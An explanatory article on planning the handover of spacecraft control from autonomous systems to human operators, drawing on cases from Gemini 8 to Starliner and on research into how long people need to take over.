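# Planning the handover of control from autonomous spacecraft systems to human operators

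## What a handover is and why it takes time in space

Spacecraft do most of their routine work through autonomous functions, which are tasks they carry out without a command from a person at that moment. For example, onboard computers keep satellites pointing the right way, steer cargo ships to space stations and switch to spare equipment when a part breaks. A handover is the transfer of control over such a function from the autonomous system to a human operator. Mission planners want handovers to be possible because automatic systems sometimes fail and because designers cannot foresee every situation. The operator may be on board, in a control centre on Earth or in another spacecraft, and the operator's location strongly affects how long a handover takes.

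### A docking that went wrong at twenty metres

On 17 February 2021 Progress MS-16, an uncrewed Russian cargo ship, was approaching the International Space Station under the control of Kurs, a radar-guided system that docks Progress ships automatically. The station's commander, Sergey Ryzhikov, was monitoring the approach from inside. According to Spaceflight Now's *Progress freighter docks with space station to help discard Russian module* (2021), Kurs failed when the ship was less than 20 metres away. Ryzhikov switched to TORU, a remote-control system that lets a cosmonaut fly a Progress from a console in the station, and docked the ship by hand.

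Accounts of the fault differ a little. The Russian space agency Roscosmos told TASS that the ship had strayed from the docking axis and that Ryzhikov took over on the recommendation of ground controllers. The station team blamed a weak Kurs signal, according to Interfax's *Weak signal from Kurs system prevented Progress MS-16 from automatically docking*. Seradata's *Soyuz 2-1a launches Progress MS-16 cargo craft to ISS* mentions an unexpected roll, and says Ryzhikov first backed the ship off to 30 metres and docked it a few minutes later. These accounts could easily describe the same event.

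Ryzhikov carried out a takeover, the operator's side of a handover, which consists of noticing that something is wrong, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. The operator can act through an override or manual control. An override is a human command that stops or replaces what an autonomous function is doing. Ordering a ship to back away is an override, even if the computer still does the steering. Manual control is direct human control of the flight path or the attitude (the direction in which the spacecraft points), and it bypasses the automatic guidance. Under *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023), the agency's rules for spacecraft that carry its astronauts, a crew that can only pick from choices offered by the automatic guidance does not have manual control. Manual control also needs more equipment than an override, because flying safely by hand requires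 displays, video, windows or some other way of seeing what the craft is doing.

The same NASA rules cover operators both on board and elsewhere. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control their craft wherever the mission depends on it, or where doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an early return to Earth. People elsewhere, usually in mission control, must have the same ability under the same conditions. When an uncrewed craft manoeuvres close to a crewed one, as Progress did, the crew must at least be able to order it to hold, continue or break away. In 2021 people on the ground advised while the station crew flew the craft. Involving both groups can improve the decision, but they also have to talk to each other during the takeover, which takes time.

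Whether there is room for that conversation depends on the available time, which runs from the start of a problem to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. The required time is how long the handover takes, from when the problem is detected to when the operator's action takes effect. A later Progress flight, MS-33, had far more time available. One of its two Kurs antennas failed to unfold right after launch on 22 March 2026, two days before docking, and NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Launches to Resupply Station Crew* (2026) already gave manual docking as the fallback. According to Anatoly Zak, in *Progress MS-33* (2026), cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov tested the TORU console about 20 minutes before taking control, let the ship fly itself to the station's vicinity, and then needed about 16 minutes to bring it in. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026)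 confirms that he piloted the docking by hand. The control system was the same as in 2021, but the crew had more warning.

### "Autonomous" and "automated"

NASA's human-rating rules use "automated" for control by a machine and "autonomous" for operation independent of Earth, without communication with mission control or real-time support from it. An astronaut steering a capsule by hand while out of radio contact is therefore operating autonomously but without automation, while a satellite that obeys a computer in a control centre is automated but not autonomous. NASA requires "autonomous" operation of every function whose loss would be catastrophic. This means the crew must not depend on Earth to stay alive, but it does not require machines to replace people.

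Independence from Earth is easy to confuse with automation because the two coincide on an uncrewed spacecraft, where machines must do anything that is done without help from Earth. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry, writes standards for such craft. Its *Space segment operability* (2025) defines on-board autonomy as the ability to manage operations without intervention from the ground for a given period.

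Definitions of autonomy also differ between fields. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) describes autonomy as achieving goals while operating independently of external control, and distinguishes it from both automation and artificial intelligence. In robotics, Cummings's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) calls a system automated if it follows clear, repeatable rules and autonomous if it makes decisions under uncertainty about an unstructured world. In aviation, a working group on remotely piloted aircraft recommended in *Autonomy and Automation* leaving autonomy out of its panel's scope. When Kurs steers a Progress to its port, it performs an autonomous function in the sense given at the start, but an automated one in NASA's human-rating vocabulary and probably to a roboticist.

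### Gaps in contact and the speed of light

An operator on board can act on a problem as soon as they understand it, but an operator on Earth also needs a contact window, a period when the spacecraft can exchange signals with a ground station or a relay.

In low orbit the horizon sets the limit. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German research satellite, flies about 520 kilometres up, where one trip around the Earth takes roughly 95 minutes. A ground station can see the satellite only while it is above the horizon. For a pass straight overhead, with an Earth radius of 6,371 kilometres, that stretch of the orbit spans an angle of

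2 × arccos(6,371 / (6,371 + 520)) ≈ 45°

or an eighth of the circle, which comes to just under 12 minutes. The real passes match: Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, who ran an AI experiment on the satellite, give a maximum of approximately 12 minutes. A fault that starts just after the satellite sets stays hidden from that station for at least 83 minutes, and often for much longer, because the Earth turns and many later orbits miss the station. More stations or relay satellites shorten the wait. Early in the experiment the team could work only by live remote control, and one planned test, which needed more than 2,000 seconds, simply did not fit into a pass.

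A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to travel between Earth and the Moon at their average distance of about 384,000 kilometres, so a question and its answer take 2.6 seconds. That delay is short enough for ordering a craft to stop, but it makes steering by hand awkward. Blocked signals are the bigger problem. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* describes two blackouts on Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon. On 6 April 2026 the Orion capsule passed behind the Moon and lost contact for roughly 40 minutes. Four days later, the plasma that forms around a capsule during re-entry cut the link again. During both blackouts, only the astronauts on board could have taken control.

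Mars is too far away for remote steering. The same article puts the one-way signal time at roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives an average distance of 225 million kilometres, which a signal takes 12.5 minutes to cross. Controllers need one signal time to learn of a fault and another to get a command back, plus however long they take to decide. With ten minutes for the decision, the required time is at least 18 minutes when Mars is close and 58 minutes when it is far away. A spacecraft can move, burn fuel or change its configuration while the signal is under way, so an instruction that was right when controllers sent it can be wrong on arrival.

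### Waiting safely

Engineers deal with these delays mainly through safe mode, a stable state that a spacecraft can hold by itself while it waits for controllers. Under the ECSS definition, the spacecraft must be able to stay in safe mode for significantly longer than the ground needs to react, and it must keep communications open so that controllers can carry out the recovery. The spacecraft may enter safe mode on its own, but the standard puts the exit under ground control, so safe mode is a slow form of handover.

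How long it must last depends on the mission. For deep-space craft, ECSS recommends at least ten days longer than the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between the spacecraft and the Earth and disrupts the radio link. Each mission also sets a ground response time, the shortest time within which the spacecraft may need controllers to react, with separate figures for ordinary and critical phases. If a spacecraft cannot reach safe mode, it enters survival mode, which also keeps it safe but without a permanent link, and recovery can then become extremely complex.

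Some phases of flight have no safe mode. A rover can stop and wait, as Eurasia Review points out, but a capsule falling through the atmosphere cannot. In such phases the spacecraft must continue on guidance that engineers have already tested, and it can hand over control only to someone on board. The "continuing supervision" of private space activities that the Outer Space Treaty requires of states therefore cannot mean constant human control.

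### Four levels of autonomy

ECSS defines four levels for how a spacecraft carries out its normal operations. It does not assign missions to these levels, but real examples are not hard to find.

- **E1: execution under ground control.** Controllers command the spacecraft in real time, and it stores commands only for safety purposes. The first InnoCube tests worked roughly this way, with the team sending commands live during a pass.
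- **E2: pre-planned operations.** The spacecraft stores a schedule that people wrote on the ground and works through it. Mars rover teams have traditionally done this, JPL explains: they sketch a route as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover executes it.
- **E3: adaptive operations.** The spacecraft responds to events as they happen. Between waypoints the Perseverance rover relies on its own navigation system, which can process images and driving plans while the rover is moving, according to ScienceAlert's *NASA rover drove across Mars without human control for two days*.
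- **E4: goal-oriented operations.** People set goals and the spacecraft replans its work to meet them. The nearest case here is AEGIS, software that in 2022 picked rock targets for one of Perseverance's instruments under objectives set by the science team. It chose among options that people had already approved, so it sits at the modest end of E4.

Perseverance appears under both E3 and E4, which suggests that the levels apply better to single functions than to whole spacecraft. The levels also don't indicate whether a person can take over. At E1 a person is already in control, but at E4 an operator may first have to find out what the spacecraft has decided to do and why, which makes the handover take longer.

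### How far machine control has come

In December 2025 an AI model planned a drive on another planet for the first time. JPL's team used Anthropic's Claude model to study orbital images and slope data of Jezero Crater and lay out a continuous path with waypoints, work that human planners normally do. Claude also wrote the commands, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Before sending anything, engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The AI did its work on Earth, so the rover was no more independent than on other days, and people still had time to review the plan.

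Satellites have gone further, with neural networks steering them directly. Djebko and colleagues trained one by trial and error in a simulator, uploaded it to InnoCube, and on 30 October 2025 let it turn the satellite by commanding its reaction wheels, spinning wheels that rotate the craft in the opposite direction. The satellite came within one degree of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The team calls it the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The accuracy figures come from the satellite's own gyroscopes, with no star tracker to check them against, so they measure how well the network controlled the turn but not where the satellite was actually pointing.

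The US Air Force Research Laboratory followed with its own small satellite. *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (AFRL, 2026) reports that a neural network controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. The laboratory also flew a "watchdog" to detect when the network was nearing situations nobody had verified, and "guardrails" to step in near preset safety limits. Both ran in shadow mode, which showed how they would have responded to the network. The flight is therefore better evidence that the network can steer the satellite than that the safeguards can take control from it.

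On InnoCube, the network issued a new command every second, too fast for anyone to review, so a separate program called the Safety Cage checked the satellite's behaviour in real time against fixed limits, such as a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second. If the satellite crossed a limit, the Safety Cage switched off the AI controller and left the satellite idle. This is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels gather enough power even while it tumbles. The operators then had to reset the system once they had a contact window.

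## What past handovers show

In the two Progress dockings described above, a cosmonaut with working controls brought the ship in safely. Six harder cases, from 1966 to 2024, better show how a handover can go wrong. For each one, it helps to know what triggered it, how much warning the operators had, and who could act, with what controls and information.

### Gemini 8: stopping a spin without knowing its cause

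On 16 March 1966 Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini 8 capsule with Agena, an uncrewed target craft. The joined spacecraft then began to roll, and Scott said they were "in a bank". Armstrong stopped the roll with the capsule's manoeuvring thrusters, but it started again at once. According to NASA, the crew were out of range of ground communications, so they had nobody to ask.

The Gemini 8 crew suspected the Agena. Scott switched its systems off and on, which changed nothing, so the crew undocked and Armstrong backed the capsule away. The spin got faster because the fault was in one of Gemini's own thrusters, which had much less mass to turn without the Agena attached. According to NASA, the rate approached and possibly exceeded one revolution per second. Armstrong had noticed that propellant for the manoeuvring system had fallen below 30 percent, a sign that a Gemini thruster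 might be the problem.

The crew saved themselves by shutting down the whole manoeuvring system and switching to a separate set of 16 thrusters intended for re-entry. These stopped the tumbling but used 75 percent of their fuel. The flight, planned for three days, ended in the seventh orbit. NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report* attributes the early ending to an electrical short in the control system. NASA's accounts differ on whether the faulty thruster controlled roll or yaw.

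The recovery didn't depend on a correct diagnosis, because the crew could shut off every suspect thruster at once and still steer with an independent backup. The backup used fuel that the capsule needed for its next critical phase, so using it meant ending the mission.

### Apollo 11: three minutes to find a landing place

During the descent to the Moon on 20 July 1969, the lunar module's computer raised an alarm with the code 1202. Neither Armstrong, now commanding Apollo 11, nor his crewmate Buzz Aldrin knew what it meant, and they had no time to look it up, so Armstrong asked Houston. According to the Planetary Society's *Apollo 11*, the crew had not seen these alarms in simulations. AmericaSpace's *The Eagle Has Landed* (2019) reports that guidance officer Steve Bales checked with Jack Garman, a colleague in a support room, and told the flight director that the computer was briefly overloaded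 but the landing could go on. Charlie Duke then relayed the decision to the crew.

The answer went through four people. The radio signal took up only 2.6 seconds of the exchange, so people spent most of the time recognising the problem and talking to each other. It helped a great deal that somebody in the chain knew the code.

The takeover came later, and Houston could do little to help. By the time the crew could look outside, they were 600 metres up with three minutes to go, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a copy of a NASA history. Armstrong saw that the computer was taking them to a spot just short of a large crater, among boulders up to five metres across. He briefly considered landing in front of the crater because scientists might find the area interesting, but decided against it. He then pitched the lander over and flew on across the boulders to smoother ground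 because an automatic descent would have ended in the boulder field, according to the mission report excerpted in *Apollo 11 Lands on the Moon* by Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins (2011).

Armstrong and Aldrin landed Apollo 11's lunar module with 25 seconds' worth of fuel left, according to The Planetary Society. The guidance system was working, but it couldn't detect rocks and was steering to a bad landing site. The handover worked because Armstrong could see the site through a window and steer the craft himself. The computer kept doing part of the work, which The Planetary Society calls "semi-manual" control. This probably helped too, by letting Armstrong pay more attention to where to land.

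### Mir: a planned takeover that ended in a collision

The clearest case of a handover that made things worse is the accident on 25 June 1997, when the cargo ship Progress M-34 struck the Russian space station Mir. The station's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was flying the cargo ship by remote control. Ground controllers had ordered the handover as a test, and no automatic system had broken down beforehand.

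The Russians wanted to know whether TORU, the manual backup, could replace the Kurs docking radar over longer distances, partly because Kurs came from Ukraine and its price had risen steeply after the breakup of the Soviet Union. According to *Collision in Space*, a case study of the human factors in the accident, cosmonauts had previously taken over with TORU within 200 metres of the station, and flight rules told them to abort if Kurs failed more than a kilometre out. In a first long-range attempt, on 4 March 1997, Tsibliyev took control of another Progress at 8 kilometres but never got a video picture. He called off the docking and steered the ship past the station using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. The crew could only guess how far it missed by, somewhere between 30 and 200 metres.

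One suspected cause of the lost picture was interference from Kurs, so the controllers switched Kurs off for the second attempt. This also left the operator without measurements of distance and speed.

Tsibliyev took over M-34 at 6 kilometres, when it was already closing at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5.0. At a steady speed, that cuts the approach from 20 minutes to about 15. He had few ways to notice the excess speed. He had to judge distance from Mir's apparent size against a grid on a television screen. Even in good conditions, a person can at best detect speed changes of 5 percent from such an image, and here the contrast was low and clouds were moving behind the station. The crew could not see the ship through the windows when a hand-held laser range finder would have helped. Controllers had also told him to save fuel for a later inspection flight around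 Mir, which gave him a reason to brake less.

The cosmonaut steering the Progress M-34 cargo ship realised it was coming in too fast when it was about 250 metres from Mir, about a minute before impact. He braked continuously from then on, but the ship hit the solar arrays and hull of Mir's Spektr module at about 3 metres per second.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how late he was. Assume steady braking in a straight line. Covering 250 metres in 60 seconds and ending at 3 metres per second means the ship was doing

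2 × 250 / 60 − 3 ≈ 5.3 metres per second

when he started to brake. It slowed by (5.3 − 3) / 60 ≈ 0.039 metres per second every second. To stop completely at that rate it would have needed

5.3² / (2 × 0.039) ≈ 360 metres

so he began braking about 110 metres, or 20 seconds, too late. The estimate is sensitive to the word "about": if the last phase took 50 or 70 seconds instead of 60, the stopping distance comes out at roughly 300 or 530 metres. But it fits the account of Valery Ryumin of Energia, the company that ran Mir. In *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR* (1997), a statement for a NASA flight review, he said that at 400 metres the ship was already too fast and drifting sideways, and that the commander decided to continue anyway.

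Simulations after the crash showed that many final manoeuvres besides braking would have avoided the station, as would making no manoeuvre at all.

Ryumin mainly blamed the commander for braking late, failing to cancel the sideways motion and not following the written procedure. He also admitted that people on the ground had made mistakes. The commander's good simulator results had reassured the controllers, who accepted a suggestion from the Cosmonaut Training Center to leave the flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, out of the operation. Energia had an obvious interest in an explanation that centred on one man. When other cosmonauts later tried a similar approach in the TORU simulator, some of them missed the docking port or hit the station. *Collision in Space* quotes Andrey Malikov as saying that the only one who braked successfully did so partly by ignoring his instructions. However,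 many of those simulations moved the ship's centre of mass in a way that made it harder to fly than the real one, so they don't clear Tsibliyev. The lack of range data is a better argument in his favour.

Lack of practice and tiredness probably contributed. Tsibliyev had a reputation as one of the best TORU operators, but Mir had no simulator, and he had last trained four months earlier, just before launch. In those four months the crew had dealt with a fire, coolant leaks and power failures, and he had taken two days of rest. The cosmonauts' pay also depended partly on completing planned tasks, which gave them a reason not to call one off.

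The crew's response to the collision went much better. They had less equipment than an hour before, but they knew what the problem was. Lazutkin had seen the impact through a window, so they knew the leak was in Spektr. They had about 28 minutes before falling pressure would force them to leave the station, and they closed the hatch to Spektr after about 11. The collision had also set Mir spinning. According to NASA, the American astronaut Michael Foale estimated the spin rate by holding his thumb up to the stars at a window and radioed the result to Moscow, where controllers fired the station's engines and stopped the rotation.

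### Starliner in 2019 and Nauka in 2021: out of reach from the ground

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first test flight in December 2019 with nobody on board. An error in its mission clock mistimed an engine burn, and the capsule used its thrusters heavily, ended up in the wrong orbit and never reached the space station. NASA said at the time that ground controllers had tried to command the burn, but the command got through too late.

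According to NASA, the joint NASA and Boeing review team investigated two software coding errors and an unexpected loss of the link between the capsule and the ground. Either kind of fault alone would have been easier to deal with. Controllers might have corrected the timing if the link had been good, and the capsule would not have needed them during the gap if its clock had been correct. Astronauts on board could have noticed the missing burn without a link, but we can only guess whether they would have started it in time.

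Nauka, a Russian laboratory module, caused a similar problem for a crewed station. On 29 July 2021, a few hours after it docked with the International Space Station, its thrusters started firing and turned the whole station out of its normal orientation. Controllers could send commands to the module only through ground stations in Russia, and the station was not passing over them. So they countered its thrust, first with the engines of another Russian module, Zvezda, and then with those of a docked Progress ship. After Nauka's thrusters stopped, the controllers turned the station back.

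They could not override the faulty function, but they could counter it with other hardware they could contact. Gemini 8's crew also relied on a second set of thrusters, but they could switch the first set off. Starliner's controllers in 2019 could do neither, because they could reach its engines only through the link that had failed.

### Starliner in 2024: flying by hand while the ground restarted the thrusters

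On 6 June 2024 Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were approaching the station on Starliner's first crewed flight when the capsule's software switched off five of its steering thrusters. The software disables a thruster if a measurement goes out of limits, for example if thrust is too low or builds up too slowly, NASA's Steve Stich told SpaceNews. In this case the problem was the pressure in the combustion chambers, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026).

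A spacecraft near a station needs control in six degrees of freedom, which are movement along three axes and rotation about three. With thrusters out, Starliner could no longer move forward and had weaker control of pitch and yaw. NASA's investigators, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, concluded that it could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again.

Williams described the takeover in NASA's podcast interview *A Record-Breaking Astronaut* (2025). Controllers asked the crew to take manual control, and Wilmore took more than an hour to fly the capsule from 260 to 200 metres from the station. He had both hands on the controls, so Williams did the talking. At intervals controllers told them to let go, then shut down and restarted one thruster while the capsule drifted and the crew hoped it would keep pointing at the station. Wilmore then took the controls again. They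 repeated this until four of the five thrusters were working.

The spacecraft covered 60 metres in an hour, or under 2 centimetres per second, about 300 times slower than Progress M-34 was moving when Tsibliyev began to brake. The low speed gave the crew and controllers time to talk, test and change their minds. According to Williams, forward thrust was the best capability to lose, because losing it was a bit like having the brakes on.

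The two astronauts were less comfortable about giving control back. With four thrusters restored, ground controllers wanted the automation to resume at 200 metres, and Williams recalled a "stomach drop" at the thought of something going wrong in the transition. At that distance, there was still room to take over again if it did. The capsule also made a planned stop 10 metres out, where the mission team checked its systems before letting it continue. It docked automatically at 1:34 p.m. Eastern time, more than an hour late.

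Starliner's docking required people to step in for two autonomous functions, the guidance that steered the capsule and the fault protection that switched off its thrusters. Wilmore took over the guidance and held the capsule in position, but flying by hand could not restore the missing thrust. Controllers on the ground had to override the fault protection. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that the investigators found manual piloting did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns.

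Nobody knew at the time how risky it was to override the software. Just after the docking, Boeing's Mark Nappi said the thrusters had "worked great" and blamed the conditions in the software. Investigators later implicated the hardware as well. Heat had probably turned part of the oxidizer to vapour on its way to the thrusters, and swollen valve seals had restricted the flow, so the software was reacting to a real loss of performance. The frequent firing demanded by the guidance system probably contributed. The investigators still thought continuing with the docking was the right choice, because backing away for a second attempt or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at higher risk. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the team had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules.

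Starliner's crew had little warning of the thruster failures in flight, although the programme had seen signs of the problem for years. Tests before the first flight in 2019 showed that heat could exceed the limits Boeing had qualified the thrusters for, and thrusters in the same part of the craft shut down on the second uncrewed test in May 2022. NASA accepted the risk without resolving it. A handover plan that assumes working thrusters should presumably have accounted for this.

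In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), published while the crew were still in orbit, Wilmore called the capsule's handling on the final approach "truly impressive" even with degraded thrusters. A year later, Williams called the restarts "a little bit nerve wracking". The two accounts are compatible because Wilmore was rating precision and Williams was describing the periods when nobody was steering.

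The astronauts came home months later in a SpaceX capsule, and Starliner returned empty. On the way down a thruster in its crew module failed, leaving one thruster for that axis of control. The investigators wrote that losing that one too "would have resulted in a loss of crew" had anyone been aboard. Manual control would not have helped, because the pilot would have had no working thruster for that axis. Boeing is now adding heat protection, changing the software so that the thrusters pulse less often, and redesigning the valves. The next flight will carry only cargo, and astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

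### Sorting the causes

Most of these cases had more than one thing wrong with them, so several appear more than once in the table.

| What got in the way | Cases | How it affected the takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No link | Gemini 8; Starliner 2019; Nauka | Gemini's crew had to diagnose the fault alone. Controllers could not correct Starliner's burn in time or command Nauka directly. |
| No time | Apollo 11; Progress M-34 | Armstrong had three minutes and little fuel to find a landing place. Tsibliyev had about a minute left when he saw the danger. |
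| Poor information | Gemini 8; Apollo 11; Progress M-34 | The crews blamed the wrong spacecraft, did not recognise an alarm, and had no measurement of distance or speed. |
| Lack of practice | Apollo 11; Progress M-34 | The alarms had not come up in the crew's simulations. Tsibliyev's last simulator session was four months old. |
| Degraded controls | Gemini 8; Starliner 2024 | A thruster fired by itself, and five others shut down. Each crew needed other thrusters, or the same ones restored, before it could recover. |

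Of these causes, "no time" depends most on the others. Tsibliyev controlled M-34 for about 16 minutes, which should have been plenty, but he had only one minute to act because he could not tell for the other 15 that anything was wrong. The shortage was more real on Apollo 11 because fuel set a hard limit, but the crew could also have started looking for a landing place sooner if they had been free to look out. Better information would have given both operators more time to act without changing the spacecraft's path.

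Poor information also did more damage than degraded controls. Wilmore successfully flew a capsule with degraded controls when he had good data and a control centre helping him, whereas Tsibliyev had poor information and crashed a ship whose thrusters worked. The two flights had very different speeds, so this comparison shouldn't carry too much weight.

The bigger difficulty is that famous failures are more likely to get into such a table than uneventful handovers. In February 1997, two days after launch, Tsibliyev's Soyuz capsule was slightly out of line within metres of Mir, and he docked it by hand. Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir* covers this in one sentence. The collision four months later led to an official commission, books, television programmes and simulator studies. Like the February docking, several earlier short-range TORU dockings drew little notice. A reader who knew only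 the famous cases would conclude that manual docking usually goes wrong, and nobody can calculate the actual failure rate without a list that includes the uneventful handovers.

Even serious events can be slow to enter the record. NASA did not classify the 2024 Starliner flight as a "Type A mishap", its most severe category, until February 2026. The investigators had recommended the classification partly so that the event would appear in the agency's mishap databases.

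The operators are also unusual. Armstrong was the commander in two of the six cases, Wilmore and Williams were trained test pilots, Tsibliyev had flown military jets, and all of them had prepared for years. Their performance is weak evidence of how a satellite controller on a night shift would cope with an unexpected fault, and even weaker evidence of how a passenger on a commercial flight would.

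## How long people need to take over, and what prepares them

Tsibliyev steered Progress M-34 for about a quarter of an hour, but realised it was approaching too fast only in the last minute before it hit Mir. His takeover would have seemed prompt if measured only by the time to his first control input. Takeover measurements must therefore cover how well people regain control as well as how quickly they respond.

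### From noticing to acting

An operator has to notice that something needs attention, put down other work and get to the right display or seat, understand what the spacecraft is doing, decide on a response, and act until the spacecraft is under control again. These steps overlap, and their order can change. Gemini 8's crew, for example, acted before they understood what was wrong.

Even noticing a failure takes more than a glance. Kaderka (2014), in *Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection*, tracked the eyes of 12 pilots during simulated lunar landings in which equipment sometimes failed. Before reporting a failure, the pilots looked longer at the part of the display where its signs had appeared. Kaderka concluded that pilots first notice a conflict between what an instrument shows and what they expect, then watch that instrument closely to confirm it.

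Understanding the situation can take pilots much longer than moving the stick. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. *Pilot-in-the-Loop Technology for Moon Landings* (French, McGrath and Rupert, 2022) uses formation flying in fast jets as a comparison for emergency overrides on the Moon, and estimates that pilots need about 20 seconds after a manoeuvre to regain full situation awareness.

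### What drivers can teach

The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these requests. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, typically when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent. They chose this endpoint over the moment when the driver's hands return to the wheel because that movement is closer to a reflex and its timing varies little between situations.

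One analysis in the review covers 520 takeover cases from the literature. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, probably because the drivers were testing the cars and watching the road. The times are also skewed because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest.

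The table shows why the average is a poor planning figure. Liang and colleagues give the averages and standard deviations, and the last column is an estimate from them. It assumes that the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. For an average m and a standard deviation s, the formulas are

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

95th percentile = m × exp(1.645σ − σ²/2)

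where the 95th percentile is the time that one driver in 20 exceeds.

| Driver and situation | Average (s) | Standard deviation (s) | Estimated 95th percentile (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.58 | 0.97 | 4.4 |
| Younger, no other task, dense traffic, urgent | 3.52 | 1.17 | 5.7 |
| Younger, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 | 1.79 | 7.0 |
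| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 | 1.84 | 7.8 |

The second and third rows have almost the same average, but the readers who were slow to take over needed over a second longer than the slow group in dense traffic. Some of the readers may have seen no reason to hurry, since people take longer when they have more time. In one experiment in the review, drivers with 3 seconds available responded after 2.07 seconds on average, and drivers with 11 seconds after 3.47.

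Very short warnings produce quick takeovers, but they also make drivers overreact, for example by braking or swerving too hard. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds, and drivers usually respond much sooner, but one study in the review found that their situation awareness was still low. Across ten studies, Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that researchers recommended with the times drivers needed. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer, so taking over well requires more than three times the average takeover time.

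Longer warnings help only up to a point, according to the review, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The review describes this relationship only qualitatively, and it still needs testing. Early warning has fewer drawbacks for spacecraft, and the crew who docked Progress MS-33 by hand had two days' notice. The drawback matters more for a controller who gets dozens of early alerts every shift and learns to ignore them.

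### Why the seconds don't carry over

Driving studies measure takeover time from an alarm, so they leave out the time before anybody notices the problem. Tsibliyev had no alarm to tell him that he was closing too fast. Drivers also take over a familiar task with a view of the road, while a docking pilot has to control three directions of movement and three of rotation. Johannes, Bronnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Operator's Reliability During Spacecraft Docking Training on Board Mir and ISS* that people never use this skill on Earth and can train it only on simulators.

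Spacecraft also respond more slowly than cars, because thrusters need time to slow a spacecraft, while brakes start slowing a car at once. Most of the time needed for a docking can therefore come after the operator's first input. Kud-Sverchkov took about 16 minutes to bring in MS-33, even though nothing went wrong during the approach.

When an alert arrives in a control room, the operator may be looking after other satellites, and may need a colleague's opinion, a manager's approval and a contact window before sending a command. This can take minutes or hours, and depends little on reflexes. Mission planners can still use the skewed distribution of takeover times and the idea that people need extra time to regain control well, but they need to measure the actual times for their own operators and tasks.

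### Out of the loop

Spacecraft operators may also watch a system work for longer than most drivers do before they have to step in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation often leaves operators to monitor it and take over when it fails. People are poor at monitoring something that rarely goes wrong, and their manual skills fade when they don't use them. They then have to take over in the situations that the automation couldn't handle, which may require more skill than normal operation.

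In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had volunteers make decisions with a computer that did varying amounts of the work. When the computer failed, those for whom it had done the most work took longer to decide by themselves and had understood their situation less well. "Out of the loop" has since become the usual name for this loss of awareness and skill.

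In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez discuss the 1997 crash of a commuter aircraft near Detroit. Ice was changing how the aircraft flew, but the crew had the autopilot on and did not understand what it was doing. Their adjustments made the aircraft harder to control. Marquez and Ramirez suggest that pilots flying by hand might have felt the change in time.

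Kessel and Wickens found in 1982 that people detected changes in a system's behaviour more slowly when they monitored it than when they controlled it. People who had first practised manual control were better monitors later. In 2001, Lorenz and colleagues gave 24 people a simulated spaceflight task in which they had to manage faults. Automation improved their performance and reduced their workload, but performance dropped noticeably when the most automated version failed. That version also left people with more attention to spare for the rest of the system, so more automation doesn't necessarily put operators out of the loop. Whether it does seems to depend a lot on how they use the time they save.

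Marquez and Ramirez then ran their own test with ten pilots in a moving simulator at NASA. Each pilot flew 32 test descents to the Moon, half by hand and half on autopilot, and had to report whether a thruster had stuck open or the radar had become noisy. Five of the pilots had failures in 24 of their descents, and the other five had failures in eight. The first group correctly identified 92 to 93 percent of the failures, and the second 78 to 83 percent. Whether the pilots flew by hand or on autopilot made no significant difference.

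The researchers calculated a sensitivity score to allow for pilots who report failures too readily. The score is d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate), where Z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Applying this formula to the group averages gives about 2.1 for autopilot and 1.4 for manual flight when failures were rare, and 2.4 to 2.6 for both when they were common. The low score for manual flight fits the idea that flying by hand uses up attention a pilot needs for spotting other faults, but it could be chance, because it comes from only five pilots.

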